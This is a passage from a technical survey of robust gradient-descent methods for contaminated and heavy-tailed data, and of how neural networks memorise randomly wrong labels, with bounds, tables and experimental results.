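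A trimmed mean removes extreme values entirely, but a robust average can also limit their influence more gradually by giving them less weight. *Improved Concentration for Mean Estimators via Shrinkage* (2025) treats the trimmed mean as one member of a family of estimators that weight each value by its distance from a preliminary estimate. It derives the same optimal error rates for this family under contamination and infinite variance.

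### The Catoni-Holland estimator

The Catoni-Holland estimator, which Holland and Ikeda adapted from earlier work by Olivier Catoni, leaves moderate values almost alone and gradually reduces the influence of large ones. It returns the number ζ that solves

Σ ψ((gᵢ − ζ)/s) = 0, with ψ(u) = 2 arctan(eᵘ) − π/2,

where gᵢ is the i-th gradient and s is a scale. Near zero ψ(u) is almost equal to u, and it levels off at π/2. A large s keeps all the values in the near-linear part, which gives the ordinary mean, while a small s gives the median. (Gaïffas and Merad state these two limits the wrong way round.) The computer starts from a guess for ζ and corrects it repeatedly, usually fewer than ten times.

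On clean data with finite variance, this estimator has the best guarantee of the three. With 10,000 samples and a 1% chance of failure, its proven error bound is about 0.07σ if the scale is accurate, compared with 0.42σ for the clipped mean and 0.45σ for median-of-means. The ordinary mean's bound is 0.10σ, lower than those of the clipped mean and median-of-means, but it rises to 10σ when the chance of failure is set at one in a million. The other three bounds rise only to 0.11σ, 0.67σ and 0.77σ, respectively. Rare failures matter because training needs a good average for every parameter at every step.

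Gaïffas and Merad offer no guarantee for Catoni-Holland when there are outliers, and their experiments confirmed that it is vulnerable to them. A likely reason is that the method sets the scale s in proportion to an estimate of the standard deviation, measured around the ordinary mean, so outliers inflate it. When one of the twelve gradients is 100, the scale is 13 and the answer is 2.9. If that gradient were 10,000, the scale would grow a hundredfold and the answer would be about 189. If s were fixed at 1, three arbitrarily large outliers would move the answer only to 1.55.

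Catoni's original approach can also tolerate some outliers. Minsker (2018), in *Uniform bounds for robust mean estimators*, treated median-of-means and Catoni-type estimators as cases of one construction and extended the guarantees to a constant fraction of arbitrary outliers. *Concentration study of M-estimators using the influence function* (2021) also gives a bound for Catoni's estimator with a limited share of outliers, under extra assumptions about them. De Juan and Mazuelas cite a proof that Catoni's estimator tolerates up to 36% corruption when the variance is finite. These guarantees do not extend to a version whose scale the outliers can control.

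All three averages take time proportional to n, but Gaïffas and Merad found that median-of-means and the clipped mean took about ten times as long as an ordinary average, and Catoni-Holland took about fifty times as long.

### Models with many parameters

A model with d parameters has a gradient with d components. The simplest approach is to take a robust average of each component separately. If each average is off by σ√η, the whole gradient is off by σ√(ηd), by Pythagoras' theorem. That error is about 32 times larger with 1,000 parameters than with one.

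Gaïffas and Merad's method, robust coordinate gradient descent, picks a parameter, computes a robust average of the samples' gradients for it, and updates it before moving to the next. Each update changes the predictions through only one input column, so it takes time proportional to the number of samples, n. A pass through all d parameters takes time proportional to nd, the same order as one step of ordinary gradient descent. They believe the method is also more accurate because each update can correct an error in the last one, whereas a full gradient step combines d errors. They acknowledge that their theory hardly explains this.

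Geometric median-of-means handles the gradient as a whole. It averages the gradients within blocks, as before, and then finds the point with the smallest total distance to the block averages. Each block average pulls on that point with the same force however far away it is, so a distant one has no extra influence. Prasad and colleagues used this estimator for heavy-tailed data, with 1 + ⌊3.5 ln(1/δ)⌋ blocks, or 17 for a 1% failure probability. Their bound on its error is

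11√(V ln(1.4/δ)/n),

where V is the sum of the variances of all d components. It covers clean heavy-tailed data only. As in one dimension, outliers are a danger once they can reach half the blocks, and finding the point requires solving a d-dimensional optimisation problem at every step.

Prasad and colleagues based their Huber gradient estimator, designed for contaminated data, on an algorithm by Lai and colleagues. It relies on the fact that outliers that move the mean also increase the variance. If a share η of the gradients sits at a distance D from the rest, these outliers move the mean by ηD and add η(1 − η)D² to the variance in that direction. At η = 1%, moving the mean by 1 requires a distance of 100, which adds 99 to the variance. The outliers therefore cannot have moved the mean far in any direction where the variance looks normal.

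The estimator first discards extreme outliers. It then uses singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the data vary most, and splits the space into a high-variance half and a low-variance half. It takes the ordinary mean in the low-variance half and repeats the whole procedure in the other, halving the number of dimensions each time. When only one dimension is left, after ten halvings for a model with 1,024 parameters, it discards outliers again and averages the remaining values.

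With unlimited data, the error is of order √(η ln d) times the largest standard deviation in any direction. At 1% corruption (η = 0.01) and 1,000 parameters (d = 1,000), √(η ln d) is 0.26, compared with 3.2 for √(ηd). However, each gradient step requires several decompositions of a d × d covariance matrix, and Gaïffas and Merad consider the estimator impractical for even moderately large d. The guarantee also requires stronger assumptions about the gradients' tails than the clipped mean's does, and covers only Huber's contamination model, the weaker of the two standard ones.

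Prior knowledge of the mean can also help when the data have many dimensions. *Robust mean estimation under star-shaped constraints with heavy-tailed noise* (2026) studies the smallest possible error under strong contamination when the mean vector is known to lie in a restricted set and the noise is assumed only to have finite variance.

### From gradient error to excess risk

Suppose the risk is a parabola with one parameter, and u is the distance from the best value. The excess risk is λu²/2, where λ is the curvature, and the true gradient is λu. Gradient descent stops when its estimate of the gradient reaches zero. If that estimate is off by e, it stops where λu = e, so u = e/λ and

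excess risk = e²/(2λ).

Gaïffas and Merad proved the same relationship for d parameters, where e is the length of the whole error vector and λ is the least curvature in any direction. Their bound has a second term for unfinished training, which shrinks exponentially with the number of updates. Because the gradient error is squared, an error of order √η gives a bound on excess risk linear in η. Separate averages for each parameter give a bound of order ηd, and the Huber gradient estimator gives one of order η ln d.

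The linear bound requires the risk to curve upwards everywhere by at least λ, a property called strong convexity. Without it, the bound contains the unsquared gradient error multiplied by the distance between the current parameters and the best ones, and is of order √η. Cutting corruption from 4% to 1% then halves the bound instead of quartering it. The logistic loss can lose its curvature as the parameters grow. Adding a penalty on large parameters restores the curvature but also changes which parameters are best. These bounds are upper limits on the expected loss, so a measured curve can lie well below them, and a curve of classification accuracy can have a different shape.

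Robust gradient descent can also fail to make progress. In linear regression, the gradients vary more from sample to sample when the model is far from the right answer, which makes the robust average less accurate. The true gradient is larger there too, so training still moves in a useful direction if η is small enough. For the Huber gradient estimator, Prasad and colleagues put the limit at a constant times

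(smallest input variance / largest input variance)² / ln d,

where the variances are those in the directions in which the inputs vary least and most. If the inputs vary ten times as much in one direction as in another, the limit is 100 times lower than for evenly spread inputs. In their simulations, training slowed as η rose, and above a certain level it never left the starting point.

Their proof divides the data into a fresh batch for each step, so T steps leave only n/T samples per gradient. Because fewer steps would leave more samples for each, faster optimisation could improve accuracy as well as save time. Marchis and Loh (2025), in *On the Benefits of Accelerated Optimization in Robust and Private Estimation*, analysed this idea for geometric median-of-means on heavy-tailed data. For strongly convex risks, adding momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, reduced the number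 of steps only by a constant factor. They gained more with the Frank-Wolfe method, an optimiser for parameters restricted to a given region, where the error for linear regression improved from order n^(−1/6) to n^(−1/5). This error still shrinks more slowly than the n^(−1/2) that ordinary gradient descent achieves when the risk is strongly convex.

### How many outliers cost nothing

A robust method can absorb some outliers with no loss beyond a constant factor, because its error on clean data is already larger than the damage they do. Lecué and Lerasle call the number of outliers at which this stops being true the breakdown number, and for their own method they found it to be of the order of

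sample size × convergence rate,

where the convergence rate is the excess risk that the best method would achieve on N clean samples.

For linear regression with d parameters and noise variance σ², that rate is σ²d/N, so the breakdown number is of order σ²d, regardless of sample size. With 100 parameters and a noise variance of 1, the method can absorb on the order of 100 outliers, which is 1% of 10,000 samples but only 0.01% of a million. More data lowers the clean-data error, so a smaller share of outliers becomes noticeable, even though the method is no more fragile. If only s of the parameters are nonzero, the problem is easier and the breakdown number falls to about σ²s ln(ed/s), where e is 2.718. With ten nonzero parameters out of 1,000 and the same noise variance, that is about 56.

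The predicted error curve is flat up to the breakdown number. Beyond it, the excess risk grows like the number of outliers divided by N, and so linearly in η. Unlike the bound for separate averages, the rising part has no factor of d.

The method behind this result applies median-of-means to differences in loss. The best model f is the one for which no other model g has a lower expected loss. Lecué and Lerasle therefore use median-of-means to estimate the reduction in loss from replacing f with each g, and search for the f whose largest estimated reduction is smallest. Their algorithm finds the block with the median reduction, takes one gradient step for f and one for g using only that block, and reshuffles the blocks. Outliers rarely end up in the median block, so counting how often each sample appears there also helps identify them.

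The proof applies only if outliers make up at most 1/768 of the data, or 0.13%, and the limit is lower for some distributions. It therefore doesn't establish a linear relationship up to 10% or 40% corruption. The proof also describes the exact solution of the search, which, as Gaïffas and Merad point out, the algorithm isn't guaranteed to find.

### Choosing the settings when η is unknown

Most of these methods need a setting that depends on η, which users seldom know. Users usually try several values and keep the one with the lowest average loss on held-out data. If the held-out data also contain outliers, that average is as unreliable as the average training loss, and replacing it with a robust average would mean choosing another setting. Oliveira and colleagues leave open whether the trimmed mean could be used without knowing η.

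Lecué and Lerasle choose the number of blocks from the data. For each candidate K, they compute the set of models that median-of-means with K blocks cannot rule out. They then take the smallest K for which that set and the sets for all larger candidates have a model in common. In their simulations with few outliers and light tails, the chosen number of blocks was at or near one, which makes the method almost the same as ERM and avoids the drawbacks of using more blocks than necessary.

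Prasad and colleagues instead train one model for each candidate η and hold a tournament. They compare two models on the region of possible samples to which one assigns a higher probability than the other. The winner is the model that more closely predicts the share of held-out data in that region. A bad sample counts only as inside or outside the region, so its size makes no difference. In their linear regression simulations with 10% outliers, the tournament winner was about as accurate as a model trained with the true η.

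## Measured curves for linear regression and classification

The bounds on robust gradient descent are worst-case limits with large constants, so they predict accuracy on a particular dataset poorly. In experiments on linear models, robust averages have worked at much higher corruption fractions than the proofs cover, at least when the outliers were random.

Gaïffas and Merad tested median-of-means, the clipped mean (which they call the trimmed mean) and Catoni-Holland, each combined with coordinate gradient descent. They compared these with ten other methods, including:

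- ERM, with both ordinary and coordinate gradient descent
- geometric median-of-means and the Huber gradient estimator, both from Prasad and colleagues
- a method by Lecué, Lerasle and Mathieu that takes each gradient step using only the block of samples with the median loss
- regression with the Huber loss or least absolute deviation
- RANSAC, which fits a model to many small random subsets and keeps the one that agrees with the most samples.

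### Simulated data with 1% outliers

The simulations used linear regression with five inputs. The clean labels followed a linear rule plus noise, which was Gaussian in one setting and heavy-tailed in the other five. The heavy-tailed noise came from a Student's t-distribution with 2.1 degrees of freedom, whose variance is only just finite. In four settings, outliers replaced 1% of the samples.

| Setting | Outlier inputs | Outlier labels |
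|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | None | None |
| Heavy-tailed noise | None | None |
| Same point, same label | One fixed point | Twice the largest clean label |
| Same point, random sign | One fixed point | The same size, but positive or negative at random |
| One direction | Far out along one fixed direction | 0 or 1 at random |
| Random directions | Far out, each in its own direction | About the size of the largest clean label, with a random sign |

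Gaïffas and Merad averaged the excess risk over 30 repetitions. They gave median-of-means and the clipped mean the true number of outliers, which users would rarely know.

With Gaussian noise and no outliers, nearly every method was about as accurate as ERM in the end, although the median-block method and the Huber gradient estimator converged slowly. With heavy-tailed noise alone, ERM did clearly worse than most of the robust methods. The Huber gradient estimator did best there and the median-block method did worst.

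Outliers hurt ERM and Catoni-Holland most, especially in the "same point, same label" and "one direction" settings. Geometric median-of-means and the Huber gradient estimator were the most accurate in those two settings, and median-of-means and the clipped mean were nearly as accurate. The gap was small in the other two outlier settings, and median-of-means and the clipped mean always converged faster.

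Outliers shift a least-squares fit more when they all pull it in the same direction, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose there are 10,000 samples, and the clean inputs have variance 1 in every direction. One hundred outliers are at the point (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) with a label of 100. They shift every fitted parameter by about 1. If each outlier's label is instead 100 or −100 at random, most of the effect cancels and the typical shift is about 0.1.

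Random labels do more damage when the inputs are extreme and share a direction. If the 100 outliers lie ten units out along one direction, with labels of 0 or 1, least squares recovers only about half of the true slope in that direction. If they point in random directions instead, it recovers about 83% of the slope in every direction. The total squared error is on average a little over half what it is when the outliers share a direction, because squaring penalises one large error more than several small ones.

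### Real datasets

Gaïffas and Merad then used twelve public datasets, six for classification and six for regression.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Samples | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| statlog | Land type in satellite images (6 classes) | 6,435 | 36 |
| spambase | Whether an email is spam | 4,601 | 57 |
| electrical | Whether a simulated power grid is stable | 10,000 | 13 |
| occupancy | Whether an office is occupied | 20,560 | 5 |
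| gas | Which gas a set of sensors detected (6 classes) | 13,910 | 128 |
| drybean | Variety of bean (7 classes) | 13,611 | 16 |
| energy | Energy use of household appliances | 19,735 | 27 |
| bike | Bicycle rentals | 17,379 | 10 |
| metro | Motorway traffic | 48,204 | 6 |
| sgemm | Speed of a matrix calculation on a graphics chip | 241,600 | 14 |
| ovctt | Time needed to convert an online video | 68,784 | 20 |
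| californiahousing | House prices | 20,640 | 8 |

They used the recipe described earlier to replace a growing share of the training rows with uninformative outliers, up to 40% for classification. The class labels in these rows were random. When the recipe adds a random disturbance to ordinary values, half of the disturbances exceed about four standard deviations, and one in a hundred exceeds about 45. When it moves a sample away from the column averages, along either the fixed direction or a new random one, it moves the sample five standard deviations.

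Each method was tuned for 50 rounds on a clean validation set, so the curves show how each performs when well tuned. Few people with corrupted data have a clean validation set, and those who have to tune on corrupted data may get worse results.

In classification, every method lost accuracy as η rose. Median-of-means and the clipped mean were generally the most accurate, and their accuracy fell only moderately between 0 and 40% corruption. Geometric median-of-means came closest to them, while Catoni-Holland was less robust.

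Some of the advantage came from coordinate gradient descent rather than from robust averages. On the gas and statlog datasets, switching to it from ordinary gradient descent could by itself improve accuracy considerably. A fair test of a robust average therefore compares it with ERM trained by the same kind of descent.

Median-of-means and the clipped mean were also clearly the best methods overall in regression, as measured by mean squared error on the test set. The Huber gradient estimator and geometric median-of-means were very robust too, and slightly more accurate on some datasets. Catoni-Holland was again highly sensitive to outliers.

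The median-block method gave unstable results throughout. Each step uses only the samples in one block, so with 82 blocks the sampling error in the gradient is about nine times (√82) as large as with the full dataset. The method converges only if its steps keep shrinking, and in the simulations it resisted the outliers but failed to reach a good solution.

### Running time

Gaïffas and Merad plotted accuracy against training time for two classification datasets. On clean data, their robust methods were somewhat slower than ERM and the Huber loss. At 15% and 30% corruption, these methods reached a higher accuracy than the alternatives, and reached it sooner than geometric median-of-means or Catoni-Holland with full gradients.

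The differences were larger in regression. The Huber gradient estimator and geometric median-of-means took longer than median-of-means and the clipped mean, by orders of magnitude on some datasets, which is a lot of extra time for a small and occasional gain in accuracy.

### Why robust methods survived 40% corruption

The proof for the clipped mean covers corruption only up to 12.5%, and the simplest guarantee for median-of-means requires most blocks to contain no outliers. The experiments went well beyond both limits, partly because the proofs allow an adversary to make every outlier's gradient point the same way, whereas the gradients of random outliers point in both directions.

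The tuning range for the clipped mean stopped at 30% clipping at each end. If 40% of the gradients were far too high, the upper clipping limit would be an outlier's value, and the average could be badly wrong. If 20% were too high and 20% too low, clipping 30% at each end would bring all the outliers within the range of the clean gradients.

Median-of-means can benefit in the same way. According to the appendix, the number of blocks could be at most a fifth of the number of samples, so each block would average at least five samples. At 40% corruption, about 92% of five-sample blocks contain an outlier (1 − 0.6⁵). The median can still be accurate if about as many block averages are too high as too low. However, the appendix also calls this setting the "block size". If the range applied to block size, blocks could have been as small as one sample, and the method could have acted as a plain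 median.

The third of the outliers that were moved in a fresh random direction were also closer to the centre than most clean samples in the gas, spambase and statlog datasets. If every column is scaled to a standard deviation of 1, these outliers lie only 5 from the centre. A typical clean sample with d columns lies about √d from it, which is about 11 for gas, 7.5 for spambase and 6 for statlog.

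Corrupted samples can also change a linear classifier's parameters without lowering its accuracy much. Their labels have no connection to their inputs, so the best prediction for them is equal probability for every class, and training on them tends to pull the parameters towards zero. Halving all the parameters brings the predicted probabilities closer together but leaves the predicted classes the same. Accuracy falls only to the extent that the corrupted samples distort some parameters more than others.

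Outliers that favour one particular wrong answer are far more harmful than random ones. In a simulation by Prasad and colleagues, such outliers made logistic regression learn the reverse of the correct rule, and a linear support vector machine, another standard classifier, got about half of the clean test samples wrong. A curve measured with random outliers therefore doesn't show how much damage an attacker could do with the same share of the data.

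Preprocessing may account for part of the measured loss. Gaïffas and Merad corrupted the data first and then scaled each numerical column by its mean and standard deviation, both of which outliers can distort. Any distortion affects robust methods as well as ERM, since it happens before training. Lecué and Lerasle left their inputs unscaled because, they noted, one corrupted row could spoil the scaling of the entire dataset.

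### Error proportional to the corruption fraction

Prasad and colleagues simulated linear regression and measured how far the fitted parameters were from the true ones. The true slopes were all 1, but the outliers had large inputs and labels of zero, so slopes of zero fit them best.

When such outliers make up 10% of the data and the model has 100 parameters, least squares recovers less than a thousandth of each true slope. The distance between the fitted and true parameters is about 10, almost the same as for a model that always predicts zero. This distance grows with the square root of the number of parameters.

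Several robust methods, including RANSAC and TORRENT, also did poorly as the number of parameters grew. TORRENT alternates between fitting a model and selecting the samples with the smallest prediction errors for the next fit. It has strong guarantees when only the labels are corrupted. But a model with all its slopes at zero predicts these outliers perfectly, so the selection step can keep them and discard good samples.

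The Huber gradient estimator had an error of about 0.1 at 10% corruption, and the error did not grow with the number of parameters. The error rose linearly with the corrupted share η, although the theorem for this method gives an upper bound of order √η. The two rates differ most, proportionally, at low corruption. If the error is 0.1 at η = 10%, a straight line through zero gives 0.01 at η = 1%, while a square-root curve gives 0.03.

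The better result is plausible because the clean data were Gaussian, for which the best possible error is of order η. The theorem also covers data with heavier tails. In this simulation the excess risk is half the squared parameter error, so if the parameter error grows linearly with the corrupted share, the excess risk grows quadratically. It would be 0.005 at 10% corruption and 0.00005 at 1%.

In the classification simulation, the error rate of the robust method also grew linearly with η.

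Prasad and colleagues also reconstructed faces from partly covered photographs. They built each reconstruction as a weighted sum of 20 standard face images and found the weights by linear regression, treating each pixel as one sample. Ten randomly placed squares covered up to 9,000 of the 32,256 pixels, or 28%. The table gives the typical error per pixel (root mean squared error) on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

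| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.21 |
| TORRENT | 0.175 |
| Self-scaled regularised robust regression | 0.13 |
| Robust gradient descent | 0.09 |
| Best possible with the 20 images | 0.05 |

The linear model was only an approximation here, so the method did not need its assumptions to hold exactly. It still failed on some photographs, as did the alternatives. The covered pixels corrupted only the labels, which is easier to handle than the simulated outliers with extreme inputs.

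### A single outlier and the LASSO

The LASSO is least squares with a penalty on the sum of the parameters' absolute values, which sets many parameters to exactly zero. People often use it when only a few of many inputs matter. Lecué and Lerasle found that a single outlier made it break down. They also plotted error against the share of outliers for both the LASSO and a median-of-means version, which was more robust.

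Their clean data had Gaussian inputs and Gaussian noise. They mixed in several kinds of bad data, including:

- identical rows with every input equal to 1 and a label of 10,000
- identical rows with the same inputs and a label of 1
- rows with random inputs between 0 and 1 and a random label of 0 or 1
- rows that followed the correct linear rule, but with correlated inputs and heavy-tailed noise.

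One row with a label of 10,000 can do so much damage because it distorts the average product of the label and each input. In the clean data, this average equals the input's true slope. Adding one such row to about 1,000 samples raises each average by 10, so inputs that have no effect on the label appear to have a large one. The penalty removes small effects, but these false effects may be larger than the real ones.

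Lecué and Lerasle, unlike Gaïffas and Merad, assumed that the tuning data could also contain outliers. They split the data into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. They used median-of-means to estimate the loss on each test part, then took the median of the five estimates. The chosen number of blocks rose with the number of outliers, as the theory requires. The user must still choose the number of blocks for the test data, which Lecué and Lerasle suggested setting in proportion to the number used in training.

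### Predicted curves for heavy-tailed noise

Wrong labels can also come from noise that is occasionally very large but does not tend to be too high or too low. Prasad and colleagues simulated this with 128 parameters and found that gradient descent with geometric median-of-means was more accurate than least squares, even with 12 samples per parameter. Its advantage shrank as very large noise became rarer.

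*High-dimensional robust regression under heavy-tailed data* (Adomaityte, Defilippis and colleagues, 2024) derives formulas for the entire error curves of Huber regression and ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared size of the parameters. The formulas apply when the number of samples n and the number of parameters d are both large, and they depend on the ratio α = n/d. The derivation uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but the predictions agreed well with simulations with 1,000 parameters.

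In their model, the inputs are clean, a share η of the labels has heavy-tailed noise, and the rest have Gaussian noise with variance 1. When the heavy-tailed noise had infinite variance, the error rose with η. The average error of ridge regression was infinite in this case, so it could not be plotted.

When the heavy-tailed noise had a variance of 1, the same as the Gaussian noise, the error of the best methods fell as η rose. Under heavy-tailed noise, a few very large label errors account for most of the variance, so the other label errors must be small. In the example that Adomaityte and colleagues plotted, half of the "contaminated" labels have a noise variance below about 0.13. A robust method can limit the influence of the few bad labels and learn from the many precise ones. With plenty of data, the predicted error of ridge regression depends only on the overall noise variance, so it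 stays the same as η rises.

The corrupted share alone therefore does not even determine whether a degradation curve rises or falls. In both cases here, the noise averages out to zero, so a suitable method can still approach the true parameters as the data grow. But when outliers all point to the same wrong answer, more data cannot remove the resulting error.

Huber regression also needed a penalty on large parameters to do well. The classical advice is to choose the cap on prediction errors carefully, but it assumes far more samples than parameters. Adomaityte and colleagues studied the case where the numbers of samples and parameters are comparable. With a small fixed penalty, Huber regression had a higher error than the minimum any method could achieve, even with the best possible cap. When they also tuned the penalty, its error matched that minimum or came very close at every level of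 contamination.

With a small fixed penalty, the best cap could also change abruptly. At 50% contamination, the error had two low points, one with the cap close to zero and one at an ordinary size. As samples per parameter increased, the best cap jumped from the first to the second. A cap tuned on a small dataset could therefore be a poor choice for a larger one.

With enough data, the squared error of well-tuned Huber regression shrank in proportion to 1/α, even when every label had infinite-variance noise. Heavier tails in the label noise raised the error but did not change this rate.

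Extreme inputs can speed up learning if their labels follow the correct rule, because a point far from the others determines the slope more precisely. For inputs with tails as heavy as those of a Cauchy distribution, which has no finite variance, the squared error shrinks like 1/α², so ten times as much data reduces it a hundredfold. This rate requires label noise with finite variance. But when Adomaityte and colleagues contaminated the inputs with a heavy-tailed distribution of finite variance, the error rose with the contaminated share.

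Another test of the theory used the daily returns of 858 stocks over 2,519 days as inputs and generated the labels from a known linear rule. The measured error of ridge regression did not match a formula that assumed Gaussian inputs, but it came much closer to one that allowed for the heavy tails of stock returns.

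## Neural networks trained on randomly wrong labels

A linear model usually has too few parameters to fit thousands of arbitrary labels, but a neural network can often fit every one. The network usually learns the pattern that most labels share before it memorises the wrong labels, so its accuracy under label noise depends heavily on how long it trains.

### Two results that seem to conflict

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced all the training labels in CIFAR-10 with random ones. Several standard networks still reached a training accuracy of 99% to 100%, while their test accuracy was about 10%, the same as guessing. On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95% of the random labels, and about 90% with the usual safeguards against overfitting turned on.

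Neural networks can fit randomly wrong labels partly because they have so many parameters. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels for n samples with d input values each. That is about 103,000 parameters for CIFAR-10, and the networks they tested on it had at least 1.2 million.

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, found that a convolutional network, a type that scans images with small filters, took about three times as long to memorise random labels as to learn true ones. According to their fitted formula, the network needs about 12 passes through CIFAR-10 to reach 95% training accuracy with true labels, and about 36 with random ones. They also trained 20 networks on the same random labels from different starting points. The networks' predictions matched on the training images but not on new ones, so the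 networks had not learned a common rule.

Rolnick and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for each clean one. The network still classified 91% of the test digits correctly.

The label counts explain most of the conflict. At this ratio, 11 of every 101 labels are correct and each wrong class has only ten, so the true class is still the most common. When Zhang and colleagues randomised every label, all ten classes were equally common, so the labels gave no information about the true class.

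Rolnick and colleagues also reused the same digit images, so each image appeared about 101 times with conflicting labels. A network could not fit all of these labels, so at best it could match how often each one occurred. The true label's lead of one is hard to detect in a single image, because random variation leaves it the most common label for only about one image in six. The network therefore has to combine evidence from thousands of similar images.

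In a separate check with 2,500 clean labels, they attached the random labels to other MNIST images instead of repeating the same images. Accuracy was essentially the same, which suggests that training ended before the network memorised these random labels, as it could have done with enough training.

### Results across datasets and networks

The table shows the highest noise level that Rolnick and colleagues tried on each dataset, with approximate accuracies. For ImageNet, an answer counts as correct if the true class is among the network's top five guesses.

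| Dataset | Random labels per clean one | Share of labels that are wrong | True class compared with each wrong class | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 89% | 1.1 times as common | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 82% | Twice as common | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 83% | About 200 times as common | 70% |

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have similar shares of wrong labels, but the correct label outnumbers each wrong label by a much larger ratio on ImageNet because the errors are spread over 999 other classes instead of 9.

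Larger networks usually withstood noise better. At the highest noise level on MNIST, the accuracy of a perceptron, a linear classifier, fell to 40%. On CIFAR-10, a network with 101 layers lost less accuracy than networks with four or six. However, *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) found this advantage only on MNIST. With random labels on CIFAR-10, it found no relationship between a network's size and its accuracy.

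### How much clean data a network needs

The number of clean labels mattered as well as their share. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a convolutional network needed about 2,000 clean labels when each came with ten random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. Including the random labels, the training sets had about 22,000 and 510,000 samples. Beyond the required amount, more data raised accuracy very little.

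The theory of random label noise predicts nearly the same factor. Adding α random labels per clean one shrinks the differences between the rates at which classifiers disagree with the labels to 1/(1 + α) of their clean size. The sample size needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of that difference, so going from 10 to 50 random labels per clean one should multiply the required sample size by (51/11)², or about 21.

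Batch size and step size also affected how well networks resisted wrong labels. Networks usually compute each gradient from a small batch of samples. Within a batch, the gradients from randomly labeled samples point in different directions and partly cancel, while those from correctly labeled samples add up. Rolnick and colleagues found that raising the batch size from 32 to 256 made a small network more robust on MNIST. When they simulated an infinitely large batch, accuracy did not fall as they added noise. They also found that smaller training steps worked better at high noise levels.

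### Accuracy peaks and then falls

Arpit and colleagues trained networks on data in which 20% to 80% of the labels were random. Accuracy on held-out data peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training labels, and then declined.

In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained a network with two hidden layers on MNIST for 200 epochs (passes through the training data). The noise was symmetric and always changed the selected labels to wrong ones. Each row averages ten runs, with accuracy measured on clean test labels.

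| Wrong labels | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy | Epoch of the peak | Epoch by which half the wrong labels were memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 98.5% | 109 | – |
| 20% | 97.3% | 85.5% | 6 | 18 |
| 40% | 96.5% | 65.9% | 5 | 20 |
| 60% | 94.8% | 43.0% | 4 | 21 |
| 80% | 86.3% | 20.0% | 3 | 23 |
| 100% | – | 0.5% | – | 21 |

The same training runs therefore produce two very different degradation curves. As noise rises from 0 to 60%, peak accuracy falls by 4 points and final accuracy by 55. Published curves are hard to compare unless it is clear whether they show peak or final accuracy. Peak accuracy is also slightly optimistic, because finding the best epoch requires clean test labels.

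With 40% label noise, the network at epoch 5 predicted the true class for 96% of the mislabelled training images and the assigned wrong label for at most 3%. By the end of training, it predicted the wrong label for 98% of them. Many training methods for noisy data use this delay in learning the wrong labels.

The delay follows from how gradients add up. Correctly labelled cats all push the network towards the same answer, while mislabelled cats push it towards nine different ones. With cross-entropy, a sample's gradient shrinks as the predicted probabilities approach its label. Once the network confidently predicts "cat" for cats, the mislabelled ones are still far from their labels and supply most of the remaining gradient, so the network can reduce its loss much further only by fitting them individually.

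Accuracy in the last row of the table is far below the 10% expected from guessing. Every training label was wrong, so the correct label was the only one that never appeared with images of a given digit, and the network learned not to predict it.

Networks can learn noisy labels before clean ones. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports this order at the start of training, on arithmetic problems and MNIST, when every step uses the full dataset. This may be because a noisy label can produce a larger gradient than a clean one. The finding does not conflict with the result from the simulated infinite batch, which averaged over all possible random labels for each image and so left no individual errors to memorise.

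Memorising errors does not always reduce accuracy on new inputs. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models learned addition from examples that included wrong answers. They first answered even the mislabelled sums correctly, and only later memorised the wrong answers. At the end of training, they still solved new sums almost perfectly.

Even when wrong labels reduce a network's accuracy, the network may still contain information about the true classes. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) examines whether the inner layers of networks trained on shuffled labels contain this information. Baygorrea and Gomes cite work by Ketha and Ramaswamy that found they can.

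### The quadratic law and the straight line behind it

The final accuracies in the table are close to the share of correct labels: 85.5% with 80% correct, 65.9% with 60% and 43.0% with 40%. *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2019) proposed a rule that explains this. When a network trained to convergence classifies new images of a class, it predicts each label as often as that label occurs among the class's training images. If 40% of the training images of cats have wrong labels, the network will misclassify about 40% of new cat images.

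To test the rule, they added noise to the CIFAR-10 labels, trained a 110-layer network on one half of the data and tested it on the other half, whose labels were just as noisy.

A prediction can match a noisy test label in two ways. Both can be the true class, which has probability (1 − η)². Or both can be the same wrong class. With K classes and symmetric noise, each wrong class has probability η/(K − 1) of being the prediction and the same probability of being the test label. The chance of a match on one particular wrong class is therefore η²/(K − 1)², and there are K − 1 such classes. Adding everything up gives the quadratic law:

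agreement with noisy test labels = (1 − η)² + η²/(K − 1).

The measured results followed this curve closely, though some were slightly lower. The law held even at 70% noise, where the network fitted only 58% of its training labels because the training procedure kept shifting and mirroring the images.

On a clean test set, only the prediction can be wrong, so the same rule gives a straight line:

accuracy on clean test labels = 1 − η.

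At 40% noise with ten classes, the quadratic law gives an accuracy of 38% and the straight line gives 60%. The quadratic law is curved because the test labels also contain errors, so using it for a clean test set would greatly overstate the loss of accuracy.

*DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) reports baseline results on clean test labels. The baseline was an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs without any protection against noise. The random labels could include the true class, so the share of wrong labels was lower than the stated noise level.

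| Stated noise | Labels actually wrong | Straight-line prediction | Accuracy over the last ten epochs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 82% | 82.7% | 86.8% |
| 50% | 45% | 55% | 57.9% | 79.4% |
| 80% | 72% | 28% | 26.1% | 62.9% |
| 90% | 81% | 19% | 16.8% | 42.7% |

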